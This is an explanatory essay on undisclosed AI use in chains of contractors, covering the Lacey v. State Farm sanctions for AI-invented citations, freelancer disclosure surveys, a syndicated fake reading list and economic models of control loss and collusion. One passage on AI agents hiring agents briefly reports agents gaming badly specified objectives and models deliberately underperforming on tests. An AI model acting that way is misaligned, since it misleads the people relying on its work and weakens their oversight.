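# Undisclosed AI use in chains of contractors, and accountability when AI agents hire other agents

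## Delegation chains and what a client can verify

Much paid work is done through a delegation chain, in which each party passes all or part of a task to another. For example, a client hires a contractor, the contractor hires a subcontractor, and someone in the chain may give the job to an AI system without mentioning it. Undisclosed AI use is any use of AI that nobody has told the receiving party about, whether or not anyone had forbidden it. The principal is the person or organisation that the work ultimately serves (in a contract, the client). An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as using tools or spending money. A delegate is any person, firm or AI agent that accepts a task from someone else, and each handover of work or authority is a hop. Holding a contractor to account for work the client did not watch is an old problem, and it has taken a newer form now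 that AI agents can themselves hand tasks to other agents and to people.

### Lacey v. State Farm

An episode in a California lawsuit in the spring of 2025 illustrates most of the problem. Jackie Lacey, a former Los Angeles District Attorney, was suing the insurer State Farm over coverage. The dispute began with her husband holding a gun in the doorway of their home in 2020 (Sawicki, 2025, *Ex-LA DA's Atty's AI Use 'Affirmatively Misled' Special Master*). The two sides disagreed over which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. The court had assigned that question to Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge serving as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case. On April 7 he asked each side for a short extra brief.

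Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The most senior lawyer, Trent Copeland of Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial. On April 9 he emailed his colleagues an outline full of case citations. He had made it partly with Google's Gemini and partly with the AI features of two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. The email did not mention any of these tools.

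Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He looked up the cases he had found himself but not Copeland's, because he had once worked at Ellis George and assumed the outline had already been checked. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools until they had been trained on them, but this policy did not cover AI research emailed by a trusted colleague. The draft then went back to Ellis George, which took on finalising and filing it. Ryan Keech, the K&L Gates partner, presumed that this would include a citation check and did not ask. At Ellis George, Copeland assumed that the drafters would check the citations.

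Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14. He found it persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read the cases. A long quotation attributed to a real 1985 decision was not in that decision, and he could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*. At about four o'clock he emailed the lawyers about both. Two hours later they filed a corrected version, with a note explaining that the two references had been "inadvertently included". The corrected version still contained half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned that AI had been used only after he had ordered sworn explanations. He found that about nine of the 27 citations in the original ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and that at least two of the cases did not exist. ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* repeats his count. Nine days after sending his outline, Copeland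 could not say whether a research tool had produced the errors or he had miscopied his notes.

Wilner struck every version of the brief and refused Lacey the documents she had asked for. He ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100, with each liable for the full amount. About $26,100 covered the cost of his own time on the matter, and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal fees. Ehrlich (2025), in *AI in the courts*, thought it the most expensive sanction of its kind up to that August. Wilner did not penalise any individual lawyer. Lacey paid none of the money, but she lost the motion, and Wilner acknowledged that she would bear that loss although she was not at fault.

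Wilner called Copeland's undisclosed use of AI "flat-out wrong" and said Copeland had put his colleagues at risk by passing on the result without telling them. K&L Gates answered that it had used no AI, had neither signed nor filed the brief, and had no reason to doubt its co-counsel. Wilner accepted that its lawyers had not known about the AI use but noted that they had not asked. He faulted them for never checking the research and, perhaps more seriously, for their part in the second filing. After being warned, the lawyers had removed the two bad items and resubmitted the rest. Both firms also argued that the brief had harmed nobody because it stated the law correctly, which Wilner called a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

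In the terms above, Lacey is the principal and the two firms are her delegates. Copeland's use of the research tools, the emailing of the outline and the return of the draft were each hops. The tools weren't AI agents in the full sense, but that doesn't affect the example. Wilner was neither principal nor delegate, but he did most of the verifying. He looked up the cases, which was an output check, a test of the delivered work. He also demanded sworn statements about who had prepared the brief and whether they had used AI, which was a process check, a test of how someone did the work and with what tools.

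Keech's declaration shows why the process check was still needed after the output check had found errors in the brief. When Wilner's email arrived, Keech was confident that the trouble probably stopped at the two flagged items, and he blamed the formatting problems they had had with the filing that day. That would have been a reasonable diagnosis if people had researched the brief. Had he known where the outline came from, he would have had reason to suspect every citation in it. Lawyers have since repeated the mistake. In June 2026, Masnick described an advocacy group's lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

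### Hidden action and hidden delegation

Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where "agent" means any delegate. A principal hands a task to someone whose interests differ from her own and whose conduct she cannot fully see. Economists call the unseen conduct hidden action.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) is the standard treatment. The delegate chooses an action *a*, which takes effort. The outcome *x* = *x*(*a*, θ) depends on that action and on a random factor θ that nobody controls, and the delegate receives a share *s*(*x*). The share can depend only on *x* because the principal sees nothing else, and she cannot tell whether a bad result comes from poor work or bad luck. If she could see *a*, she could penalise any departure from the agreed action and divide the risk sensibly. Since she cannot, she has to make his pay depend on the outcome. A risk-averse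 delegate then bears the risk of bad luck, and still puts in less effort than she would have chosen. In Holmstrom's worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run on average before it breaks down, and his pay depends on how long it does run. The best contract of this sort produces half the effort that a contract based on visible effort would.

The paper's main result is that any additional information about the action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. This is the economic case for process checks such as logs and site visits, which can be worth having even when they are inconclusive, though the result doesn't account for the cost of collecting the information. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) warned against taking the word "effort" literally. The hidden action can just as well be the choice between reading a case and pasting in a chatbot's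 summary of it. His later work covers delegates with several tasks, only some of which the principal observes, and teams whose members can "free-ride on the efforts of others", in the Nobel organisation's words as Board Agenda (2016) quotes them. Two firms that each leave the citation check to the other are close to the second case.

Hidden delegation is a further problem that Holmstrom's model does not cover. In the model, the principal knows whom she hired, and both sides agree on how likely each outcome is for any given action. She needs that agreement to infer anything from the result, and without it she judges the work by the wrong standard. A confident, well-organised outline with precise page references is decent evidence of care if a senior litigator wrote it, since a person who had not read the cases would struggle to produce one, but it is hardly evidence of care if a language model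 wrote it. Vahedy saw the outline and knew who had sent it, but he did not know how it had been produced, which he needed to know to interpret it.

A client also chooses a delegate for things that do not pass to whoever the delegate hires, such as a licence, a track record or insurance. If someone else did the work, she paid for those without getting them.

### Three losses

Complaints about undisclosed AI use tend to conflate three problems. A client may not know that AI was involved, may be unable to judge the quality of the work, or may not know who is responsible for a fault. A client can easily have one of these problems without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

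K&L Gates did not know about the AI, but any of its lawyers could have checked the citations by looking them up. Even if Lacey's lawyers had labelled every AI-written sentence in the brief, it would not have helped her tell a strong privilege argument from a weak one, which is a judgment people hire lawyers to make.

Judging quality is also getting harder in one respect, even as AI tools improve, because their mistakes are now often subtler. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes legal mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Fake cases seem to be declining. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had 2,334 entries according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 at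 the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 logged for the last quarter by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI and does not consider the problem a major one. But most of these cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so they don't involve a chain of lawyers. The database also includes only mistakes that somebody caught. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law, which a search for the case name will not find.

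In *Lacey*, it was always clear who was accountable. A lawyer who presents a paper to an American federal court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, so Wilner had names to start from. The same approach works in more complicated chains. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them and spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. Outside the courts, work often comes with no such certification. A client whose translation or market report came from an unnamed freelancer three steps down the chain may know that the work is bad, and even that AI produced it, without knowing whom to pursue beyond the firm she paid.

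### When it matters how the work was done

Undisclosed AI use sometimes does the client no harm, most clearly when she can test the work completely and easily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. It rates mathematical proofs and formally verified code as highly verifiable, because a machine can check them and the parties need not trust one another. A client who wants a proof of a stated theorem, and has software that checks every step, gets the same thing whoever or whatever wrote it. Open-ended research is at the low end of the scale and requires a trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

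Testing work completely is hard. A program can pass every test the client thought to write and still fail in a case nobody thought of. Some parts of a legal brief are easier to check than others. One search shows whether a case exists, but checking a quotation means opening the decision, and checking that the decision supports the argument means reading it. Judging whether the argument was the right one to make means paying another lawyer. At some point, checking costs as much as the work. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about offices generally, where double-checking can take up the hours that AI saved. Specialist tools need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research systems hallucinating at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those figures are probably out of date,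 but they cover the kind of product Copeland was using. When a full test costs too much, the client has to trust whoever did the work, and hidden delegation prevents this because the client doesn't know who that was.

For some work, even a thorough check of the output is not enough, because the client also cares about how the work is done. For example, if a subcontractor pastes a client's confidential medical records into a public chatbot, the summary may be flawless, but the records have still gone somewhere the client never agreed to. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the more background a task requires, the more private information it exposes, and that tasks requiring little background are easier to give to less trusted parties.

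In other jobs the client is paying for a person's own judgement or voice. A journal editor who sends a manuscript to a reviewer wants that reviewer's opinion, but Fortune (2026) mentions a study that found more than half of researchers are probably using AI tools when they review. A starker case reached the English courts in 2026, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). A police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the victim's statement most likely to bring the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence unchanged but condemned the method, saying that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way". The objection would stand even if every fact in the statement were accurate,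 because a court hears such a statement in order to hear from the person harmed.

Research on human behaviour is the hardest kind of work for a client to verify. Suppose a company commissions a survey of five hundred shoppers and a subcontractor has a language model fill in the forms. The answers may be plausible, and may even resemble what real shoppers would have said, but they are not observations of anyone. The company has no real answers to compare them with, because it commissioned the survey to get those answers.

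### Three kinds of chain

*Lacey* involved the most familiar kind of chain, in which people hire people and one of them uses AI. Contract law and professional practice developed around human delegates, and much of both still applies here, since there is a person to question at each step and a firm that can be made to pay.

In a chain of AI agents hiring AI agents, one agent may direct others, or agents of equal standing may pass work among themselves. Hidden action could become less of a problem, because software can record what it does, and Tomašev and colleagues expect monitoring to be easier for routine tasks. For high-stakes tasks, they think the cost of assurance may make a human the cheaper delegate. Incentives are harder to apply, because Holmstrom's contract relies on the delegate disliking effort and fearing a bad outcome, and it is far from clear that pay can motivate an AI agent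 in that way. The penalty therefore has to fall on the person or firm that runs the agent. An agent's aims can still differ from those of whoever delegated the work. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they point to agents that satisfy badly specified objectives in unintended ways, and to experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. An agent several steps away in the chain may also be working for someone else.

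Tomašev and colleagues also raise a subtler worry about long delegation chains. People who accept an authority follow some of its instructions without thinking them over, and organisation theorists call this range of instructions the zone of indifference. Today's AI models comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. If agent A passes a slightly wrong instruction to B, and B to C, each may forward it without question, leaving the error uncorrected. This also happens in human chains, as it did when an associate saw no reason to question a senior lawyer's citations. But an associate can at least notice something odd and call to ask about it, and Tomašev and colleagues want designers to make agents hesitate in a similar way.

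The remaining kind is AI agents hiring people. Software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns jobs to workers and sets their targets, and Tomašev and colleagues criticise current practice for its effects on stress and job quality. When an agent does the hiring, the worker may not know whether a human set the task or on whose behalf. The worker can also pass the job to another AI system without telling the agent, which then has the same difficulty as any other client in verifying who or what did the work.

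## Why contractors do not report their use of AI

The most detailed evidence comes from online freelancing, where contractors deal with clients directly and often have no company rules to follow. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, recruited through Upwork, Fiverr and three other platforms, about how they used AI and what they told clients. They then surveyed 100 freelancers and asked 145 clients matching questions. They also collected the clients' AI policies, asking clients without one to write one. Finally, they asked another 100 freelancers what they thought each policy allowed and what they would do under it.

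About 79 percent of the freelancers used AI for work, and 81 percent of the clients encouraged it to some degree. The interviewees handled disclosure in five ways.

| Practice | Interviewees | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Only if asked | 16 (39%) | Give a general answer when the client raises the subject |
| With reassurance | 9 (22%) | Mention AI as a supporting tool and stress that they made the decisions |
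| Depends on the job | 8 (20%) | Disclose for sensitive or competitive projects, but not for routine ones |
| Up front | 5 (12%) | Mention AI in proposals, contracts or notes with the delivered work |
| Never | 3 (7%) | Treat AI as irrelevant, or fear that the client will value the work less |

In the larger surveys, 25.9 percent of clients expected freelancers to report AI use without being asked, while 8.6 percent of freelancers said they would. About 54 percent of freelancers and 41 percent of clients thought there was no need to disclose it. Most clients therefore didn't expect a voluntary report, but those who did would usually not get one. The freelancers and clients surveyed were not working for each other, so these figures show a difference in attitudes, not how many jobs went wrong. None of the freelancers described an open conflict with a client over AI.

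Part of the gap arises because freelancers think their clients already know. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time from the work alone. One interviewee, who also worked as an instructor, could tell when students used AI and assumed that clients could too. If a client said nothing, this freelancer took it as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their ability to tell at 3.11 on a five-point scale, on which 3 meant about half the time. Both figures are guesses, since Hwang and colleagues did not test anyone's ability to spot AI work. The platforms also offered clients no tools for detecting it. A freelancer can therefore believe that a client has accepted the use of AI when the client does not know about it.

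Clients who banned AI expected freelancers who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often decided against it because disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. Where a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought reporting was unnecessary, but about half of the freelancers thought they would have to volunteer it. Clients therefore tend to hear about AI use only when they don't much mind it.

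Freelancers knew that a client who objected to AI use could end the contract or ask for a refund, and few expected the platform to take their side. But they thought such clients were rare and worried more about falling behind competitors who worked faster or charged less. The paper's title comes from one freelancer's remark that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

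Contractors who expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use are usually right. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, comparing trust in people and firms that disclosed AI use with trust in those that did not. Ober (2025) reports some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16 percent on learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms disclosed AI use in advertisements, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Trust still fell when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Schilke and Reimann add in EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

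In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined what people object to. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who said she had begun using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns, and when prompted they described her conduct as unusual, as avoiding her own work or as insincere. The other 54 had no concerns, so the penalty is an average over people who react quite differently. The penalty is also not simply for getting help. In a study described by PsyPost, 1,215 people read about hypothetical employees and rated those who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from a human coworker.

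Having AI use exposed by someone else seems to damage trust more than admitting it. Schilke told Ober that trust suffers most when a third party reveals the AI use. In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Readers who were told at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17 percent less of the information. But the source lost more credibility when readers learned afterwards that it had concealed the AI use. Readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages that carried no disclosure, so the writer's reputation fared best when the AI use was never discovered.

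Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend their own money to punish others for using AI. One group earned a bonus by counting emojis in pictures, in some cases with a language model's answers available. A second group, of 491 people, could then give up some of their own money to destroy that bonus. They destroyed an average of 36 percent of it when they could see that someone had used the AI on every task, and 32 percent when the person reported having done so. For people who had no access to AI, the figure was about 10 percent. People who said they had not used the AI lost slightly more than people who visibly had not, presumably because some of those deciding did not believe them. Nobody could stay silent about their AI use or was caught hiding it, so the experiment does not show how people punish concealed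 use when they discover it.

For a contractor, disapproval can also mean lower pay. In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found that people consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. This held across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, including studies with real payments to gig workers. Clients may push for a discount even if the contractor hasn't admitted using AI. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, one of whom described clients who offered less, saying they could do the work with AI too. A freelancer who volunteers that AI did much of the work supports that argument. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

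Two studies suggest that disclosing AI use does less harm in some cases. Atlassian, a software company, ran an experiment in spring 2026 in which 961 American office workers judged the same email from a hypothetical colleague. Mentioning AI made them 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. But among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use, the impression that AI users were lazy almost disappeared, and they rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who did not mention AI. Atlassian did not assign people to those teams at random, so people who already liked AI may account for some of the difference. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some disclosures of AI use do not cause the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann describe.

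It is less clear whether the penalty will fade as more people use AI themselves. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of language models punished heavy AI use less, but Schilke and Reimann found that frequent use made no difference. Atlassian still found a large penalty in 2026, when 94 percent of the workers it surveyed used AI.

### How many employees hide it

Surveys of employees differ widely on how many hide their AI use, largely because they ask different questions. In a survey of 48,340 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 percent of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own, Business Insider reported. EMARKETER's *AI at work* cites a 2025 report by the software company Ivanti, in which 32 percent kept their AI use secret from their employers. HRreview's *Most workers 'hide their AI use as training gap widens'* reports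 the highest figure, 81 percent, from a survey of 2,000 British employees, but this is the share of weekly AI users who said they did not *always* disclose their use, so it includes anyone who has ever failed to mention it. In Atlassian's survey of 1,006 Americans, nearly 80 percent said they were entirely open with managers and peers about their AI use.

Concealment may be declining. WalkMe, another software company, asks American workers whether they have passed off AI-generated work as their own. The share saying yes fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026, according to *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many of these surveys come from companies that sell workplace software or training, and all depend on people admitting something they may prefer to hide.

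How employees disclose AI use is also an imperfect guide to how contractors do. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found situations in which people would tell colleagues, but not clients, about their AI use. A firm may therefore know that its staff use AI without its clients knowing.

### When disclosure pays

A contractor who has used AI can tell the client or keep quiet. Let *c* be the cost of telling, such as a lower fee. Let *p* be the chance that the client finds out anyway, and *L* the contractor's loss if that happens. Telling is the cheaper choice only if

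*p* × *L* > *c*

Conscience also matters to some people. The freelancers who disclosed their AI use up front told Hwang and colleagues that honesty and professionalism required it.

Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a market report and AI saves her $400 worth of time. If she tells the client, he will take $200 off the fee. If he finds out on his own, he will demand a full refund and cancel a follow-up job worth another $1,000 to her, so *L* is $2,000. She estimates a 5 percent chance that he will find out. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of $100, while telling him costs $200, so she stays silent. Telling him would be better for her only if the chance of discovery were above 10 percent. The table shows what happens when the client changes one of these terms.

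| Situation | Chance of discovery (*p*) | Loss if discovered (*L*) | Expected cost of silence | Cost of telling (*c*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $200 | Silence |
| Client permits AI | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $50 | Telling |
| Client audits more often | 15% | $2,000 | $300 | $200 | Telling |
| Client imposes a larger sanction for hiding AI | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | $200 | Telling |
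| Client bans AI | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $2,000 | Silence |

Under a permissive policy, a contractor loses less by reporting her AI use, but she may also lose less by hiding it, because a client who is relaxed about AI may not care much if he discovers it later. If *L* fell to $500, silence would cost her only $25 and she would again have no reason to report it. To get reports, the client has to permit AI use but still object to hiding it.

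More frequent audits work only if the freelancer knows about them, because she acts on her own estimate of *p*. Visible monitoring can also discourage useful work with AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 workers on Upwork to sort blurred images with the help of an AI system that was right 85 percent of the time. When workers knew that an evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the evaluator had been instructed to judge expected accuracy. Their worry about how they would be judged was reasonable, since workers whom Almog later asked to rate others gave lower ratings to those who relied on AI.

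With a larger sanction, the client need not check more often. But the threat is weaker for a freelancer who has little money or can easily find other clients. The sanction also has to apply to hiding AI use rather than to the use itself, because penalising the use would also penalise contractors who disclose it.

Under a ban, the freelancer in the example loses the same $2,000 whether she admits using AI or is caught, but admission makes the loss certain. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost at any audit rate below 100 percent, so the freelancers who read a ban as a reason for silence were reasoning correctly. Audits can still discourage her from using AI at all, because once the chance of discovery passes 20 percent, her expected loss is greater than the $400 of time she saves. A client who also wants to hear about violations has to treat people who come forward more leniently than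 people he catches. Hwang and colleagues recommend that platforms create safe harbours, which protect workers who disclose.

Bans without much enforcement seem neither to prevent AI use nor to get people to disclose it. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66 percent of office professionals had used AI tools for work despite thinking the tools were not permitted.

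### Concealment, indifference and misunderstanding

The inequality describes concealment, where a contractor hides AI use because they think the client would object. Most of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because they found disclosure unnecessary or awkward, not because they feared a bad reaction. One compared it to discussing with a boss which software you use to send emails.

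Their belief that clients can usually tell makes *p* large, which would favour disclosure if discovery were harmful. But a freelancer who thinks that the client has noticed and said nothing will conclude that discovery is harmless, so *L* is close to zero and there is no reason to speak up. Threats are a poor remedy for this indifference because these freelancers don't think they are hiding anything. Sixteen of the 41 interviewees said they would disclose if the client asked, so a direct question about AI is probably the easiest measure available to a client. A question will not stop someone who is prepared to lie, and the emoji-counting experiment suggests that clients may not believe an honest "no".

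Some contractors hide their use of AI and others see no need to mention it. Both are common, and the client can't tell which is happening. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a Slingshot survey in which 45 percent of employees kept quiet about their AI use. Among the youngest workers, 47 percent said this was because they worried about being judged. Older workers mostly said they saw no need to mention it.

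Other contractors misunderstand the rules. Freelancers in the surveys considered drafting emails a minor task, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Clients also considered generating ideas major, while many freelancers considered it minor if they did it early on. A freelancer whose client allows AI "for minor tasks" could therefore use it to write to the client's customers and sincerely believe there was nothing to report. Some policies that clients had labelled "no AI" still allowed it for drafting or administrative work. Freelancers generally thought that restrictive policies allowed more AI use than they did, and that permissive policies allowed less.

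Heavier sanctions would punish these people for the client's poor drafting. Hwang and colleagues recommend policies with concrete examples of permitted and prohibited uses, and reporting duties that increase with the AI's share of the work. Under their proposal, a freelancer might report nothing for minor uses, add a brief note where AI supported the work, and summarise the process where it contributed substantially. Fully automated work might need approval in advance. Clearer rules might help, since freelancers said they would follow the policies as they understood them, and those who had seen explicit AI policies before were better at interpreting new ones.

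A client who doesn't know why a contractor hasn't disclosed AI use would do well to start with a clear policy and a direct question. These steps take little effort and resolve most cases in which the contractor misunderstood what was expected or didn't bother to disclose. A contractor who then gives a false answer can hardly claim misunderstanding or indifference, so the client can save audits and sanctions for contractors who do this.

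## How checking weakens as layers are added

A client can ask a contractor whether AI was used, but the contractor may not know what happened further down the chain. Two large American newspapers were in this position in May 2025, when they printed a reading list with many books that did not exist.

### The Heat Index supplement

The list appeared in "Heat Index", a summer guide that came with the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. Only five of the 15 books on the list were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The other ten were made up and credited to well-known novelists. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* describes one of them, a thriller attributed to Andy Weir in which a programmer discovers that an AI system has become conscious.

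Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had put the guide together in February with the help of AI. His client was King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and puzzles to newspapers. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) quotes him as saying that he normally checked what AI gave him but had not done so this time.

King Features had a strict policy against staff or freelancers creating content with AI, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. The company said Buscaglia had not disclosed his AI use. The policy may have been its main safeguard, since Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's material.

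The newspapers relied on King Features in turn. Victor Lim, an executive at the Sun-Times' owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company had never routinely reviewed inserts from King Features. Because the supplier was a newspaper publisher, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process", he said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the guide either, according to the paper's own article, *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Its publisher told Bauder that the paper had used King Features material for more than 40 years.

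Readers had even less information. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that the Sun-Times cover carried only the newspaper's name, with no sign that the section came from outside. A book podcaster noticed the fakes after the paper was published.

Anyone in this chain could have found the problem in a few minutes by searching for the titles, but each company had a reason to think checking was unnecessary. The list also looked more trustworthy at each step because it gained a syndicate's name and then a newspaper's, although nobody at either is known to have checked it.

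### Control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson offered an early model of what goes wrong in long chains. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why firms do not grow forever. He let *a* stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If every hop preserves the same fraction, the share that remains after *n* hops is

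*a*ⁿ

With *a* = 0.9, one hop leaves 90 percent and four hops leave 66 percent. (Williamson counted levels of staff instead of hops, so his exponent is one less than the number of levels.)

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or drawing along a line. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of them. A drawing of an owl, copied by eighteen people in turn, ended up as a cat. People who passed on stories often believed they had kept everything important. Williamson concluded that control would weaken with distance even if everyone in a firm wanted the same thing, and would weaken further if they did not. The loss affects both instructions passed down and information passed up.

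This limits a firm's size because each new level adds workers faster than it adds useful work. If every manager oversees five people and *a* is 0.9, another level multiplies the workforce by 5 but the output by only 4.5. At some point the extra wages exceed the extra revenue.

Williamson assumed that *a* was the same at every level, and he did not explain where it came from. He also assumed that losses only accumulate, with nobody lower down correcting errors made higher up. This is doubtful for contractors, because a written specification can pass through any number of firms unchanged, and a subcontractor who has the client's own brief can correct a contractor's misreading of it. In the Heat Index case, information was lost on the way up. If King Features' account is right, its rule against AI covered Buscaglia, but information about his use of AI did not pass back up the chain.

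Later economists tried to derive control loss from people's incentives. Mookherjee's 2009 survey, *Incentives in Hierarchies*, concludes that they have not fully succeeded. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) produced the most awkward result for Williamson. In their model, supervisors also shirk unless somebody supervises them. If people know when someone is watching, they work only then, so every hour of work at the bottom takes an hour of supervision at each level above, and the owner soon runs out of hours. But if checks come without warning, one supervisor can keep several people working. The owner can repeat this at every level, so supervision no longer limits the firm's size.

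Mookherjee reports that this result holds under several more realistic assumptions. In 1994, Yingyi Qian again found a limit, but only by assuming that a slack supervisor reduces output directly as well as through the people supervised. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn side with Williamson and cite a mathematical refutation of Calvo and Wellisz. The distinction between announced and unannounced checks is useful to a client whoever is right about the size of firms, because a contractor who knows that the client reads only the first delivery has little reason to be careful with later ones.

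### Supervisors who would rather not report

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, dropped this assumption. He studied three-tier structures of a principal, a supervisor and a worker, such as a government agency, its contractor and a subcontractor.

Suppose the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only that they have arrived. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many were faulty. If he earns a fixed fee and has no private dealings with the worker, he has no reason to lie, so the principal learns what he knows by paying only that fee.

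Suppose the supervisor is a contractor who later subcontracts to the worker on terms the principal never sees. If the principal pays less when the contractor reports more faults, the contractor and the worker together earn the most when the contractor reports as few as possible, and they can share the gain. In this example, the principal cannot get honest information at any price, so she has no reason to hire a supervisor.

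In a chain with undisclosed AI use, a contractor can end up covering for his subcontractor without anyone offering a bribe. If he discovers that the subcontractor used AI against the client's rules, he can pay to have the work redone, or tell the client and risk his fee. He can also pass the work on and say nothing, in which case neither of them loses anything unless the client finds out.

Tirole described two ways to protect the client from collusion. If she can observe a result that depends on quality, she can tie the contractor's pay to it, which gives him a reason to press the subcontractor for good work. She also loses nothing from collusion if the contractor is willing to bear all the financial risk of the job, because he then pays for any faults himself. Few small contractors could afford to do this.

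The kind of report the supervisor makes also matters. In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor can suppress evidence but cannot invent it. Mookherjee explains that the principal can then get the truth by rewarding the supervisor for unwelcome evidence, though she may have to pay him extra for bearing the risk this creates. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that collusion costs the principal nothing extra in a similar model where the supervisor monitors effort and reports hard evidence. A client should therefore prefer dated drafts and research notes to a contractor's assurance that he checked, provided they are hard to fake. She can also bring in a checker from outside the chain. Mookherjee describes a model by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée in which external auditors cross-check internal ones who may be colluding with the workers.

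### What gets through several checks

Even honest reviewers miss things and skip checks. Let *r* be the chance that a given layer checks the work, and *d* the chance that a check finds a given fault. If the layers act independently, the share of faults that survives *n* of them is

(1 − *rd*)ⁿ

The table compares layers that always check with layers that check one time in five. In both cases, a check finds half the faults.

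| Layers | Faults surviving if every layer checks | Faults surviving if each checks one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |

One careful reader therefore does better than five casual ones, and it would take seven to beat her. A client who knows only how many firms handled the work can't tell which column applies.

Adding a layer of review can even mean that fewer faults are found, if it leads the other reviewers to relax. Suppose one reviewer checks everything and finds half the faults, and the client then hires a second reviewer of equal skill. If both start skipping checks equally often, each must still check at least 59 percent of the time for the pair to find half the faults.

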